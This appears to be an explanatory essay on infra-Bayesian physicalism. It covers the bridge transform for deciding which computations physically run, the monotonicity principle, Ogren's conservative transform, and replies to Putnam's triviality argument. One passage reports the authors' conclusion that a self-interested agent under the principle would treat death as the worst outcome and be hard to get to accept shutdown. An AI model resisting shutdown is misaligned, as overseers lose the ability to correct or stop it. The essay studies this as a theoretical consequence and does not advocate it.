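| Θ | The set of contributions that the agent considers possible | Every contribution on which the screen matches the output |
| α, a subset of Γ | The outputs that the physical world leaves open | {0}, so H is running |

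With more than one program, α can contain more information than which programs are running. Suppose two programs each output 0 or 1, and a light comes on if their outputs agree. If the light is on and nothing else depends on the programs, α is {00, 11}. The physical world then fixes a relation between the outputs without fixing either of them. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations. A program can also run partially, for example if the physical world determines that its output is even but not which even number it is.

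### The definition

The bridge transform turns Θ into a new set of contributions, Br(Θ), over triples (*y*, α, *x*). Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 says that a contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which *y* is a member of α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, we get a member of Θ if we replace each *y* with *s*(*y*), delete the weight on any triple where *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then ignore α.

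In symbols, the second condition is

pr(χ(*s*∗θ)) ∈ Θ for every *s*: Γ → Γ,

where *s*∗ makes the replacement, χ deletes the weight on triples where the new output is not in α, and pr drops α from what remains.

The first condition prevents the correct outputs from contradicting the manifest facts. The second tests whether α is too large. If α contains several computational universes, the physical world should not determine which of them is correct. We should therefore be able to reshuffle the outputs within α, without changing the physical world, and get a result that the agent considers possible. If Θ does not allow the result, the physical world had already ruled out one of those outputs, and α should not have contained it.

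One permitted choice of *s* leaves every *y* unchanged, and for that choice the condition requires that θ belong to Θ once we ignore α. Kosoy and Appel also prove that ignoring α throughout Br(Θ) gives exactly Θ. The transform therefore adds beliefs about which computations run without changing what the agent already believed about programs and physics.

### A screen, a rock and a lamp

Suppose the agent has no idea whether H outputs 0 or 1. It believes that the physical world follows a probability distribution φ₀ if the output is 0, and φ₁ if the output is 1. For every number *q* from 0 to 1, Θ then contains the distribution in which the output is 0 with probability *q* and 1 with probability 1 − *q*, and the physical world follows φ₀ or φ₁ accordingly. Θ also contains every contribution with lower weights.

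First, suppose that a screen shows H's output. To test whether H might not be running, we put some weight on the triple in which H outputs 0, α is {0, 1} and the screen shows 0. We then apply the function that changes every output to 1. Since 1 is in α, we keep the weight, and it is now on a world where H outputs 1 and the screen shows 0. Θ gives that world no weight, so the original triple fails however little weight we put on it. If α is {0} instead, the change to 1 takes us outside α, so we delete the weight. That leaves a contribution with no weight anywhere, which Θ always allows. Only the triple with α = {0} passes, so H is certainly running.

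Suppose the physical world contains only a rock, which is in the same state whatever H outputs. We put all the weight on the triple in which H outputs 0, α is {0, 1} and the rock is in that state. If we change the output to 1 and keep the rock the same, Θ allows the result too, so the triple passes. The upper probability that H is not running is therefore 1, which means H isn't guaranteed to be running. H may still be running, because triples in which α is {0} also pass, and the 2021 transform never excludes this possibility.

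Between these cases, H's output may affect the physical world without fully determining it. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.7 and off with probability 0.3 if H outputs 0. If H outputs 1, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

*d*(φ₀, φ₁) = ½ × (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5.

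Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 says that, for one program with two possible outputs and complete uncertainty about which it gives, the upper probability that the program is not running is 1 − *d*(φ₀, φ₁). For the lamp this is 0.5. The following contribution reaches that figure:

| H's output | α | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | On | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | Off | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | On | 0.5 |

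If we leave the outputs alone and ignore α, the lamp is on with probability 0.7 and off with probability 0.3, as φ₀ requires. If we change the output to 1, we delete the last row. The remaining weights are 0.2 for on and 0.3 for off. φ₁ allows up to 0.2 and 0.8, so the contribution passes. If we moved another 0.1 from the last row to the first, changing the output to 1 would put a weight of 0.3 on H outputting 1 with the lamp on, which is more than the 0.2 that φ₁ allows.

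We can picture the lamp as having a controller that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs H and turns the lamp on if the output is 0 and off if it is 1. On tails, it ignores H and turns the lamp on with probability 0.4. These rules give exactly the two distributions above. Kosoy and Appel prove that we can always split two distributions into a part that depends on the output and a part that doesn't. They also prove that the first part can't be smaller than the total variation distance.

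This distance depends only on the part of the world that Φ describes. Suppose there are two such lamps, each with its own coin. The chance that both controllers ignore H is 0.25. If Φ describes both the lamps and the coins, the upper probability that H is not running is also 0.25. If Φ describes only the lamps, some of what depends on H is left out, so the two distributions overlap by 0.45 and the upper probability rises to 0.45.

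An agent that wants H to run can use these results by assigning a loss of 0 if H runs and 1 if it doesn't. It judges an outcome by the worst expected loss, which is the upper probability that H is not running. This is 0 for the screen, 1 for the rock and 0.5 for the lamp. The worst expected loss is therefore 0 if the agent starts a computer that displays H's output, and 1 if it does nothing and the world contains only things like the rock. The agent again has a reason to start H, provided that its hypothesis doesn't connect the rocks to H's output.

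All of this depends on the agent's uncertainty about H. If it were already certain that H outputs 0, Θ would not allow H to output 1 in any physical world. Changing the output would then always lead to something impossible, so even the rock would fail the test and the agent would have to count H as running. Ordinary probabilities don't solve this problem, so the theory needs Knightian uncertainty about mathematics.

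### What a physical world guarantees

Proposition 2.7 gives a simple limit on the manifest facts. For a physical world *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of computational universes that can occur together with *x*:

*S*(*x*) = {*y* : some member of Θ gives positive weight to (*y*, *x*)}.

By the proposition, α never contains anything outside *S*(*x*). More computations run when α is smaller, so this limit guarantees that at least some run. If the screen shows 0, *S*(*x*) is {0}, and α must also be {0}. The rock's state is compatible with both outputs, so the limit guarantees nothing about H.

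The limit does not depend on how probable anything is. A lamp that is on is compatible with both outputs of H, so here too the proposition guarantees nothing, even though the probability of H not running is at most 0.5 by Proposition 2.6. We generally need the full definition to find out how much is running.

Kosoy and Appel tested the rule on the standard model of an agent, in which an environment sends the agent observations and receives its actions. If nothing in the environment simulates the agent in situations it never meets, the computations guaranteed to run are those of the agent's program on the histories that occur. If the agent also cares only about its own experiences, its expected loss is the same as in the standard model.

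Kosoy and Appel write that the idea of reshuffling outputs is not what originally motivated the definition, and they rest most of their case for it on its mathematical properties. For example, α should contain everything that the physical world revealed about the programs, so we should learn nothing new if we treat α as the physical world and apply the transform again. They prove that we don't. But other rules might share these properties. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists as future work the search for a set of requirements that only one bridge transform could satisfy.

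### From manifest facts to a loss

The loss function *L*(*y*, α) depends on what programs output and on what the physical world determines about them. It does not depend directly on *x*, so the agent can keep the same loss when Φ changes.

Kosoy and Appel's agent usually has several hypotheses. It applies the bridge transform to each one separately and then averages the results, because averaging the hypotheses first can change the answer. Suppose the agent thinks a screen is equally likely to show H's output or, because of crossed wires, the opposite. H certainly runs under either hypothesis. But if the agent averages the two hypotheses first, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever H outputs. The distance between the distributions is then zero, so under the averaged hypothesis H might not be running. If Φ described the wires as well as the screen, the order would make no difference.

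An agent that cares about its own experiences can define its loss in terms of its own program. Kosoy explained to Filan how such an agent could find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own source code with a red room as input, where the output might be to lift the left hand or the right. If the physical world would look different depending on that output, the universe runs the program on that input, which means that the agent sees a red room.

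The agent also uses α when it compares plans. To evaluate a plan, it supposes that its program follows that plan, but it should not suppose this for every set of memories on which someone might run the program. A simulator could start the program with memories of events that never happened. Kosoy explained that if the agent treated its response to false memories as part of its plan, it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. It therefore takes responsibility for what it does after a sequence of observations only if the universe also ran its program at each earlier point in the sequence, and the remembered actions are ones it would have taken.

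Kosoy and Appel illustrate values about the world outside the agent with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by a fixed rule. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the number of gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. For any number of steps, there is a program that calculates a cell's later state from the earlier states of the cells around it. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if, in every computational universe in α, the programs output the later states when given the earlier ones. The agent can then look for gliders in the real patches.

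A loss over the simulated town could work the same way, with programs that calculate each moment of the town's life from the one before. The agent would not have to say how a computer should store the town, but it would need an exact theory of how people and houses behave. Kosoy and Appel had not worked out what to do if such a theory involves chance.

### One copy or eighty

The manifest facts contain no information about how many machines run a program. If one screen shows H's output, α is {0} or {1}. Adding a second screen with the same output leaves α unchanged. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of an agent on a given input or 80, and that the number of copies isn't well defined.

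Kosoy's argument starts with two servers in different rooms that run the same program. They seem to run two copies of it, and presumably still do if someone moves them into the same room. But some single computers calculate every byte twice, in case cosmic rays cause an error, and it is unclear whether such a computer runs one copy or two. If it runs two, we might also wonder whether a computer with thick wires runs more copies than one with thin wires. She concludes that there is no fact about the number of copies, only about whether the computation runs, perhaps with some probability.

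The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that copies are easy to count. It does not show that one computation in a thousand separate places must matter exactly as much as one computation in one place, because a concept with unclear boundaries can still have clear cases. But unlike a loss over α, a loss that counts copies must specify how to treat the doubled bytes.

This means that rocks can't outweigh computers just by containing more instances of a computation. Even if gravel contained a million instances of H, they would contribute no more to the loss than one would. The same holds for Tomasik's very simple computations, however often they occur.

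The agent also gains nothing from a second, identical town, except insurance in case the first one stops. But if the two towns receive different letters, they run on different inputs, and the loss can treat them separately. Two identical towns that exchange letters also form a larger computation that a single town would not run.

The bridge transform does not count copies of a computation separately, which is the view Bostrom called Unification. It therefore still has the problem he found in an infinite universe, where H would run somewhere by chance whatever the agent did.

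### Varying the output instead of the state

The bridge transform and Chalmers's strong conditionals both involve circumstances that may never arise. Chalmers fixes the computation and varies the physical system's state, whereas Kosoy and Appel vary the program's output.

If the automaton had done something else, we would have put different conditions into the sets *a* and *b*, but Putnam's rock would have been the same. The rock therefore doesn't guarantee that the automaton's program is running.

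A watch with a dial satisfies every strong conditional for an automaton without inputs, but it fails here as the rock does, because its hands would move the same way whatever the simulated town's program produced. The letter box that records letters to a town whose people never reply also fails, because its marks depend on which letters arrive and would be the same if the townspeople reacted to the letters differently. In both cases, we can find the town only by using labels that we worked out separately.

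The bridge transform has no labels for us to adjust. If we renamed every physical world in Φ, it would give the same results under the new names. The transform connects H to the physical world through Θ, the agent's belief about which outputs can occur with which physical worlds. Under the hypothesis that rocks would look different if H's output were different, rocks would still run H. The reply to Putnam is therefore only as strong as the agent's reasons for rejecting such hypotheses.

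Kosoy and Appel's agent can suppose that 7×9 is 64 as long as it hasn't worked out the right answer. It does this by keeping only the contributions that give no weight to any other answer. Because it doesn't have to describe an impossible world, or judge which impossible world is most similar to the actual one, Putnam's complaint about similarity between possible worlds does not apply.

The definition doesn't mention causes either. Θ only contains information about which outputs go with which physical worlds. This avoids the dispute over whether one state of Putnam's rock causes the next, but it also means that the rule counts very many computations as running. Suppose an agent believes that a soap bubble takes the shape with the least surface for its volume, but doesn't yet know what that shape is. A program that calculates the shape would then run in every bubble, because if its answer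 were different, the bubbles would look different.

The rule can count too many programs as running, even on an ordinary computer. In Curtis-Trudel's example, a laptop sorts a list slowly because it runs selection sort and not mergesort. But the two programs give the same sorted list, and an agent that knows this cannot change the output of one without changing the output of the other. If the laptop's final state reveals the sorted list, both programs count as running. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that if one program's output is a known function of another's, the agent can omit the first output from the calculation and add it afterwards without changing which computations run.

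To distinguish the two ways of sorting, the agent needs programs that output the intermediate steps, such as the order of the list after ten comparisons. Likewise, if the loss mentions only a program that outputs the town's final population, anything that reveals the correct number is enough to run that program, even if nothing resembles the lives of the inhabitants. Chalmers captures those lives by requiring separate physical parts that interact in the right way, whereas Kosoy and Appel's agent has to include in its loss programs that output what happens in the town along the way.

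The agent doesn't have to choose between readings of the machine made of three-level gates, which runs a thriving town on one reading and a ruined town on another. Both towns run if a change in either town's history would mean a change in the machine's physical states. A single α then includes the facts about both towns, and the loss function scores that α as a whole. Someone still has to decide how much the ruined town should add to the score, but this is now a question about the agent's values.

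## Whether the bridge transform can say that a computation is not running

Under the 2021 bridge transform, an agent that wants program H to run has a reason to start its computer. But an agent that wants to prevent a computation has to be able to conclude that the computation is not running, and the transform never allows that conclusion.

Suppose a program N simulates a person having a long nightmare. It outputs 1 if the person wakes up screaming and 0 if not. The agent's loss is 1 if N runs anywhere and 0 otherwise. A computer is about to run N and show the output on its screen, but the agent can switch it off first.

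### Why any program might be running

In the rock example, the triple in which H outputs 0 and α is {0, 1} passed the test, but so did the triple in which α is {0}. This is an instance of downward closure, which Kosoy and Appel state as Proposition 2.4. If a contribution in Br(Θ) gives weight to a triple (*y*, α, *x*), and we move that weight to (*y*, α′, *x*), where α′ is a subset of α that still contains *y*, the new contribution is also in Br(Θ).

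It holds because a smaller α makes the test easier to pass. The test then deletes more weight, and lowering the weights of a contribution in Θ always gives another contribution in Θ. The smallest α we can reach this way is {*y*}, and then every program is running. So whatever the agent believes about physics, it must allow that every program might be running.

Kosoy and Appel wanted this so that a more detailed description would only ever narrow down what the agent considers possible, and their Proposition 2.10 shows that it does. Suppose one hypothesis describes a rock only by its temperature, which doesn't depend on N. A finer hypothesis might add the arrangement of the rock's grains, and if that arrangement depends on N's output, N is running. An agent that had concluded from the coarse hypothesis that N was not running would then have to take that back.

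As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent can't stop worrying at any level of detail. Even a description in terms of quantum fields might leave out some smaller structure that encodes a great many suffering people.

### A loss that no act can lower

The agent judges each act by its worst expected loss, and Proposition 3.1 shows what happens to that figure if the agent's beliefs are downward closed. For any loss *L*, let

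*L*ₘₐₓ(*y*, α) = the highest value of *L*(*y*, α′) for any α′ that contains *y* and lies within α.

The worst expected loss is then the same for *L*ₘₐₓ as for *L*, so the agent acts as if every program that might be running and would make things worse by running is running.

For the agent that wants to prevent N, *L* is 0 if α is {0, 1} and 1 if α is {0} or {1}. But {0, 1} contains both smaller sets, so *L*ₘₐₓ is 1 in every case. The agent's worst expected loss is therefore 1 whether or not it switches off the computer.

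| | Agent that wants H to run | Agent that wants N not to run |
|---|---|---|
| The computer runs the program | 0 | 1 |
| The computer is off | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the two acts have equal losses, as they did under the threat from Putnam's theorem, but now because the agent can't exclude the possibility that something runs the program, rather than because rocks certainly run it. Either way, if reaching the switch takes even a little effort, the agent will let the nightmare run. The argument doesn't depend on what N does, so it applies to every computation that anyone might want to prevent.

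Downward closure alone does not produce this result. An agent that gave hidden instances of N an ordinary probability of 1 per cent would have an expected loss of 0.01 with the computer off and 1 with it on, so it would switch the computer off. An agent that counted instances would also switch it off, because the computer would add one instance to however many the rocks contained. Kosoy and Appel's agent assumes the worst and doesn't count instances, so neither reason applies to it. Kosoy has pointed out that assuming the worst is harmless here unless the agent's uncertainty allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. Her theory allows this because of how she wants hypotheses to behave when the agent refines them.

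### The monotonicity principle

Since the agent acts on *L*ₘₐₓ, we might as well require its loss to have that form. Under this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never raise the loss. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

In her example, an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Program R computes what the agent does after seeing a red room, and program G computes what it does after seeing a green room. The principle requires that running one program is at least as good as running neither, and that running both is at least as good as running only one. It doesn't determine whether the red room is better than the green room.

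Suppose the agent finds red rooms so unpleasant that it would rather have no experiences at all than be in one. We can give it losses that express this and then work out *L*ₘₐₓ:

| What the universe runs | The agent's own loss | The loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither R nor G | 4 | 10 |
| Only R | 10 | 10 |
| Only G | 1 | 6 |
| Both R and G | 6 | 6 |

Given its values, the agent should prefer having no experiences to seeing both red and green. But it acts as if seeing both were better, because it can't rule out that it is already in a red room. For the same reason, it treats seeing only green as no better than seeing both.

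Kosoy and Appel concluded that an agent that cares only about its own experiences must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome, and can never object to the creation of another copy of itself. In the loss function they suggested for such an agent, only the best-off copy counts. They noted that it would be hard to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down. They also concluded that an agent that cares about the wider world must regard the destruction of everything as the worst outcome. It can't regard the creation of a new, unconnected world as a change for the worse, however horrible that world is.

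The principle restricts only how the loss depends on which programs run. The loss may still depend in any way on what they output. If the agent's decision affects how the dream in N goes, the agent can prefer a dream with less screaming, but it can't prefer that nobody has the dream. Kosoy thought that the dependence on outputs changed little overall, and that seems right for someone who wants to prevent suffering.

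### Accepting the principle or escaping it

People seem to have preferences that break the principle, since most of us can imagine a world worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

They thought it most plausible that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but that human beings are not perfect physicalists. We did not need to be perfect physicalists to evolve, and it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as a special part of the universe. On this view, human values need a theory of agents who treat their own point of view as special even though it has no special place in physics. Kosoy later sketched such a theory, in which each hypothesis also specifies what a particular person does and observes in each physical world. The loss can depend directly on these actions and observations, and it need not obey the principle.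 But each hypothesis must then include a translation from physics into that person's observations, and defining values over computations was attractive partly because it avoided such translations.

The next possibility was that something is wrong with the theory. They mentioned a simple repair, keeping only the contributions in Br(Θ) with the largest sets α, but rejected it at the time because it interferes with refinement.

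The third response reinterprets the preference for death. Death is irreversible, so an agent facing it has never died before and can't be certain what follows. If the agent gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst outcome without breaking the principle. This preserves the formal constraint, but it seems to misdescribe people who would choose death over agony, because most of them want the agony to stop, whatever they expect afterwards.

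Finally, one could accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy and Appel argued that this might do less damage than it seems. They considered an AI that learns a person's values and then pursues them under this constraint. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future worse than that, but they thought something must already have gone terribly wrong for those to be the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no incentive to. The exception they found was an AI trying to satisfy both Alice and Bob, which might give each of them a separate world, and Alice's might contain what Bob regards as atrocities.

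This defence works best if harmful computations compete with good ones for the same resources, because the agent will then use the resources for the good ones. It doesn't help if a harmful computation is a by-product of something useful, or if, as with N, stopping it takes effort and brings no other benefit. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that they could easily have overlooked some failures. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to it.

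### Keeping only the largest sets

In April 2025, Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and credited Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The paper calls the 2021 rule the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one.

It starts by asking what a belief about running computations should look like, before any physics comes in. A computationalist hypothesis is a set of contributions over pairs (*y*, α). As before, the set must be closed and convex, and must allow lower weights. It must also meet two conditions:

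1. Its contributions give weight only to pairs in which *y* is a member of α.
2. If we take any contribution in the set, replace each *y* with *s*(*y*) for some function *s* from Γ to Γ, and delete the weight wherever *s*(*y*) is not in α, the result is still in the set.

The second condition prevents the agent from being sure of an answer that nothing has computed. Suppose there are three computational universes, and the agent thinks universe 1 could be correct while α is {1, 2, 3}. It must then also think universe 2 or universe 3 could be correct with the same α. In Ogren's example, the agent can't know that 7×9 is 63 unless something in the world computes it.

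Neither condition forces the agent to consider smaller sets α. It can therefore be certain that α is {0, 1}, which means that N is not running. The liberal transform always produces computationalist hypotheses, but only ones that leave open the possibility that everything runs. The conservative transform can produce all of them. It works as follows:

1. Apply the liberal transform to the agent's hypothesis.
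2. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is maximal if we can't move any of its weight to a larger α, or add weight to it, without leaving the set.
3. Add every contribution that we can get from these by changing the outputs with a function *s* and deleting the weight that falls outside α.
4. Add all weighted averages and limits of the contributions we now have, and then every contribution with lower weights.

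Step 2 uses an ordering called the information order. Step 3 is included because the maximal contributions might not satisfy the second condition by themselves.

If the agent switches off the computer, the physical world doesn't depend on what N outputs. The liberal transform then allows α to be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. No contribution with weight on {0} or {1} is maximal, since we can move that weight to {0, 1}. Step 2 therefore leaves only {0, 1}, which doesn't change when step 3 changes the outputs. So N is certainly not running, and the loss is 0. If the computer runs N, the screen shows the output, so α can only be {0} or {1}, and the loss is 1. The agent therefore has a reason to get up and switch the computer off. Adding a watch with a dial doesn't change this result, because the position of its hands doesn't depend on N's output.

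Switching to the conservative transform doesn't change the worst expected loss for agents that want computations to run. If a loss is never negative and obeys the monotonicity principle, it is highest where α is largest, so the worst case is always among the maximal contributions. The conservative transform keeps those contributions and adds nothing that the liberal one excluded. The earlier results about H, the screen, the rock and the lamp therefore still hold.

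Computationalist hypotheses also have other desirable properties. Ogren proves that if we mix several of them, or keep only what they have in common, we get another computationalist hypothesis. Suppose a second program outputs either 0 or 1, and N will start exactly when it outputs 0. Another result implies that the second program must then be running. This is reasonable, since nothing could act on the second program's output without that output making a difference to the world. Ogren regards such results as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

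### What happens when the agent learns more

The conservative transform lacks the property that motivated downward closure. Ogren shows this with two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single possible physical world φ. The hypothesis ⊤ allows every contribution, while Ξ allows only those in which universe 1 is correct. Ξ refines ⊤ because it rules out some possibilities and adds none.

| Hypothesis | Pairs (*y*, α) the liberal transform allows | Pairs (*y*, α) the conservative transform allows |
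|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Ξ | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Under the liberal transform, moving from ⊤ to Ξ only removes possibilities. Under the conservative transform, the same move adds (1, {1}), which the agent had excluded. If the two universes stand for N's two possible outputs, the agent is at first certain that N is not running. Once it rules out one of the outputs, it becomes certain that N is running, and its loss rises from 0 to 1 although nothing else about the physical world has changed.

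A finer description of the world can have the same effect. If the agent describes the rock only by its temperature, the conservative transform gives N a loss of 0. If the agent also describes the arrangement of the grains, and that arrangement depends on N's output, the loss becomes 1.

The first row of the table shows another problem. The hypothesis ⊤ expresses complete ignorance about how computations and physics are connected. The liberal transform preserves that ignorance, but the conservative transform turns it into certainty that there is no connection. Kosoy describes the conservative rule as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. That assumption is rash for an agent that fears N, because an agent that had never thought about gravel would be sure that nobody was suffering in it.

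The agent can protect itself by considering several hypotheses. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to a hypothesis on which only the computer's screen depends on N, and 0.01 to one on which the grains in a rock depend on N whatever the agent does. Because the agent transforms each hypothesis before averaging, its worst expected loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 with the computer off and 1 with it on. Under the liberal transform, both figures would be 1. But this protection covers only possibilities to which the agent has given some probability.

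In 2021, Kosoy and Appel expected the simple repair to impair the agent's ability to learn in some way. The conservative transform is essentially that repair with step 3 added, and Ogren's counterexample confirms that it conflicts with refinement, but only for agents whose losses break the monotonicity principle. A loss that may rise when the agent learns more is still an improvement on the liberal transform, which gave an agent that wanted only to prevent N no reason to do anything.

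Nobody seems to have shown whether learning suffers. The relevant result would be a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she and Appel had not proved any. She expected simple bounds to hold, for instance if the agent could run an experiment, at little loss, to find out which universe it was in. In 2025, Ogren still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory.

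Kosoy thinks that the monotonicity principle is right about something in learning that still holds after the change. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding something that depends on the program's output, but it can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running, because examining a rock can't rule out some finer structure that depends on that output. Under the conservative transform, the agent's confidence that N isn't running must therefore come largely from the hypotheses it started with.

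An agent that wants to prevent N also has more trouble learning about N, because it can't run the program to see what happens. It can still use rough methods that narrow down the output without determining it. Ogren concedes that this reluctance to run N may interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to ignore the harm done by computations on one trusted computer. The agent could then learn what N does, but only by running the computation it wants to prevent.

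Some earlier work also needs checking, including *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum physics. In the version Kosoy described to Filan, the universe measures every observable quantity at once. Each quantity follows the usual quantum probabilities, but the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. The agent therefore plans for the worst correlations, which under the monotonicity principle are those that make the fewest computations run. For an agent that wants to prevent some computations, the worst correlations could be different. Ogren notes that several of the proofs rely on the principle, and lists quantum mechanics without it as a direction for future research.

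## Whether what runs depends on who describes it

Under the conservative bridge transform, an agent's confidence that nobody is having the nightmare comes largely from the hypotheses it started with, and another agent might have started with different ones. Searle thought every account of implementation ends up like this, with no fact about what runs until someone supplies an interpretation. Some philosophers agree or nearly agree with him about implementation but deny that this is a problem.

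### Keeping the simple mapping account

The philosopher Paul Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account without restrictions, and so accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain runs. He argues that critics need a further premise to turn this into an objection to computational theories of mind. That premise, which Chalmers named the computational sufficiency thesis, is that any physical system that implements the right computation thereby has a mind. Most of Putnam's and Searle's opponents accept the thesis and try to show that the bucket doesn't implement the program. Schweizer rejects the thesis instead.

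Schweizer's reason is that other sciences manage without strict sufficient conditions. Geologists have none for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. Scientists keep these categories because they are useful, and settle borderline cases by convention. He thinks having a mind is also a matter of degree and depends on many capacities, such as using language and planning.

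The restrictions that other philosophers place on implementation then become requirements on a good explanation. Schweizer borrows the example of a vending machine that sells cans of Coke. To explain the machine, we need a description in which the inputs are coins, the outputs are cans, and the internal states follow the causal route from one to the other. We could also map the outputs to flasks of vodka, but that mapping explains nothing the machine does. Similarly, a computational theory of language would have to fit what neuroscientists know about the brain, and predict both what people will say and which state their brains will be in next. Schweizer accepts that a bucket of water also implements the program in such a theory, but doesn't think this matters, because the bucket doesn't talk and a psychologist has nothing to explain by calling it a computer.

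That is a good answer for a psychologist. But an agent with a loss over computations has adopted a version of the premise that Schweizer rejects, since by its values, running the town's computation is enough to make the world better. Schweizer doesn't discuss such agents. If the agent gave up the premise, its loss would also have to depend on what the physical system does, such as whether it talks. The agent would then have to work out what counts as talking under each new physics, and it would struggle to value a town that sends no letters.

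The agent might still use Schweizer's standard, predictive success. He compares treating something as a computer with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a thing because doing so helps us predict it. We can describe the same clock as a collection of molecules, a thermometer, a timekeeper or a doorstop, depending on our interests. But Schweizer regards predictive success as objective, and treating a desktop computer as a computer makes it far easier to predict, while treating a stone as one helps very little. A loss could therefore count H as running wherever describing a system as running H makes it much easier to predict.

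But how much easier prediction gets when you know the program depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate the motion of every atom in the desktop would gain nothing from knowing its program. As an agent got better at physics, it would have to count fewer and fewer towns as running, although nothing had happened to them.

### Choosing a labelling scheme

Curtis-Trudel makes the relativity explicit by saying that a system implements a computation relative to a labelling scheme, which is a particular way of grouping the system's physical states and mapping them to the computation's states. Putnam's recipe gives the rock a different scheme for each automaton. If we keep to the scheme for the automaton that alternates between A and B, we can make an informative, if dull, prediction that a rock in B will next be in A.

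He turns his comparison with counting cards into a parody of the triviality argument. We could get almost any number from a pack by counting half-cards, thirds of cards and so on. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial, because the context of a "how many" question settles what to count.

Context also settles how to label circuits. Engineers design present-day chips to have one stable state near 0 volts and another near 2 or 3 volts, so they have good reason to group the voltages that way. Which state they call 1 is partly a convention, and some early computers used the opposite convention. For brains, the right labeling scheme is an open empirical question, and several schemes may fit everything researchers know.

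Once we fix a scheme, whether a system implements a given computation is an ordinary fact, and we can be wrong about it. A loss function could therefore include a scheme, but somebody would have to choose it, and the choice can determine which systems count as computing. Curtis-Trudel supposes that the best schemes for digital computers group states by electrical properties, while the best schemes for brains group them partly by chemistry. Brains then don't compute relative to the first kind of scheme, and digital computers don't compute relative to the second. He accepts that scientists with different schemes may sometimes talk past each other, and suggests that they say which scheme they mean.

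This works for scientists, who can keep using both schemes. But an agent deciding whether to move the town from silicon to a new material has to know whether the town will survive. The agent could count the town as running if the town runs under at least one suitable scheme, but then the agent needs a general test for which schemes are suitable. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general account of which schemes to prefer, and he takes no position on whether any of them is naturally privileged.

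It is also unclear whose context the loss should use. If it uses the agent's, the agent can lower its loss by taking up a project that suits a more convenient scheme. If it uses the context of whoever wrote the loss, the scheme may cover only the machines that person had in mind. If it uses the machine owner's, the town would stop running if the owner lost interest in it and kept the machine on as a heater, even though every circuit carried on as before.

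A labelling scheme, like Scheutz's groupings, would tie the loss to a theory of physics. The bridge transform seems to do better, because a loss that depends only on *y* and α contains no scheme.

### A rock that encodes the answer

The transform still depends on how the hypothesis Θ connects programs to physics, and a suitable Θ brings Putnam's rock back.

Suppose that H outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. One grain of a rock is in one of two conditions, *r*₀ or *r*₁. Under the hypothesis that the grain is in *r*₀ if H outputs 0 and in *r*₁ if H outputs 1, Θ contains every contribution that gives weight only to the pairs (0, *r*₀) and (1, *r*₁).

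The grain now serves as the screen that shows H's output. Any triple in which α is {0, 1} fails the test, because changing the output leads to a pair that Θ does not allow, such as (1, *r*₀). H is therefore certainly running under both the liberal and the conservative transform, so an agent that believed this hypothesis would have no reason to start its computer.

Kosoy and Appel do not discuss hypotheses of this kind, so the example and the arguments below about its probability are not theirs.

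Filan did ask Kosoy a closely related question, whether someone has to specify carefully which physical situations count as which programs. She answered that the agent starts with a prior that allows any connection between programs and physics, or none, and that evidence then narrows down the hypotheses. She thought the prior should favour simple hypotheses, as physicists do.

Evidence is good at ruling out false general rules. Suppose a hypothesis connects twenty grains of the rock to twenty programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1, by a code written in advance. The agent examines the grains, runs the programs on a computer and compares the results. If the grains are like coin tosses unrelated to the programs, the chance that all twenty match is about one in a million. By contrast, the rule that a laptop's screen shows the output of whichever program someone loads will keep passing such tests.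 Someone could write the code for the grains after seeing the results, as with the keys for the blowing sand, but that code would need a separate entry for every program and would not help predict the output of a twenty-first.

A hypothesis about H alone is much harder to test. Suppose that H outputs 0 and the grain is in *r*₀. A rival hypothesis is that the grain is in *r*₀ whatever H outputs. The two hypotheses differ only about what would accompany an output of 1, which H never produces, so they fit every possible observation equally well. The agent can't settle the matter by running H, and if it tries, H will be running anyway. It can favour one hypothesis over the other only on the basis of its prior.

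A simplicity prior favours the rival, because the Putnam-style hypothesis has to specify H and how the grain depends on H, as well as describe the rock. If this takes 100 extra bits, and the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit, the Putnam-style hypothesis gets about 10³⁰ times less weight than the rival.

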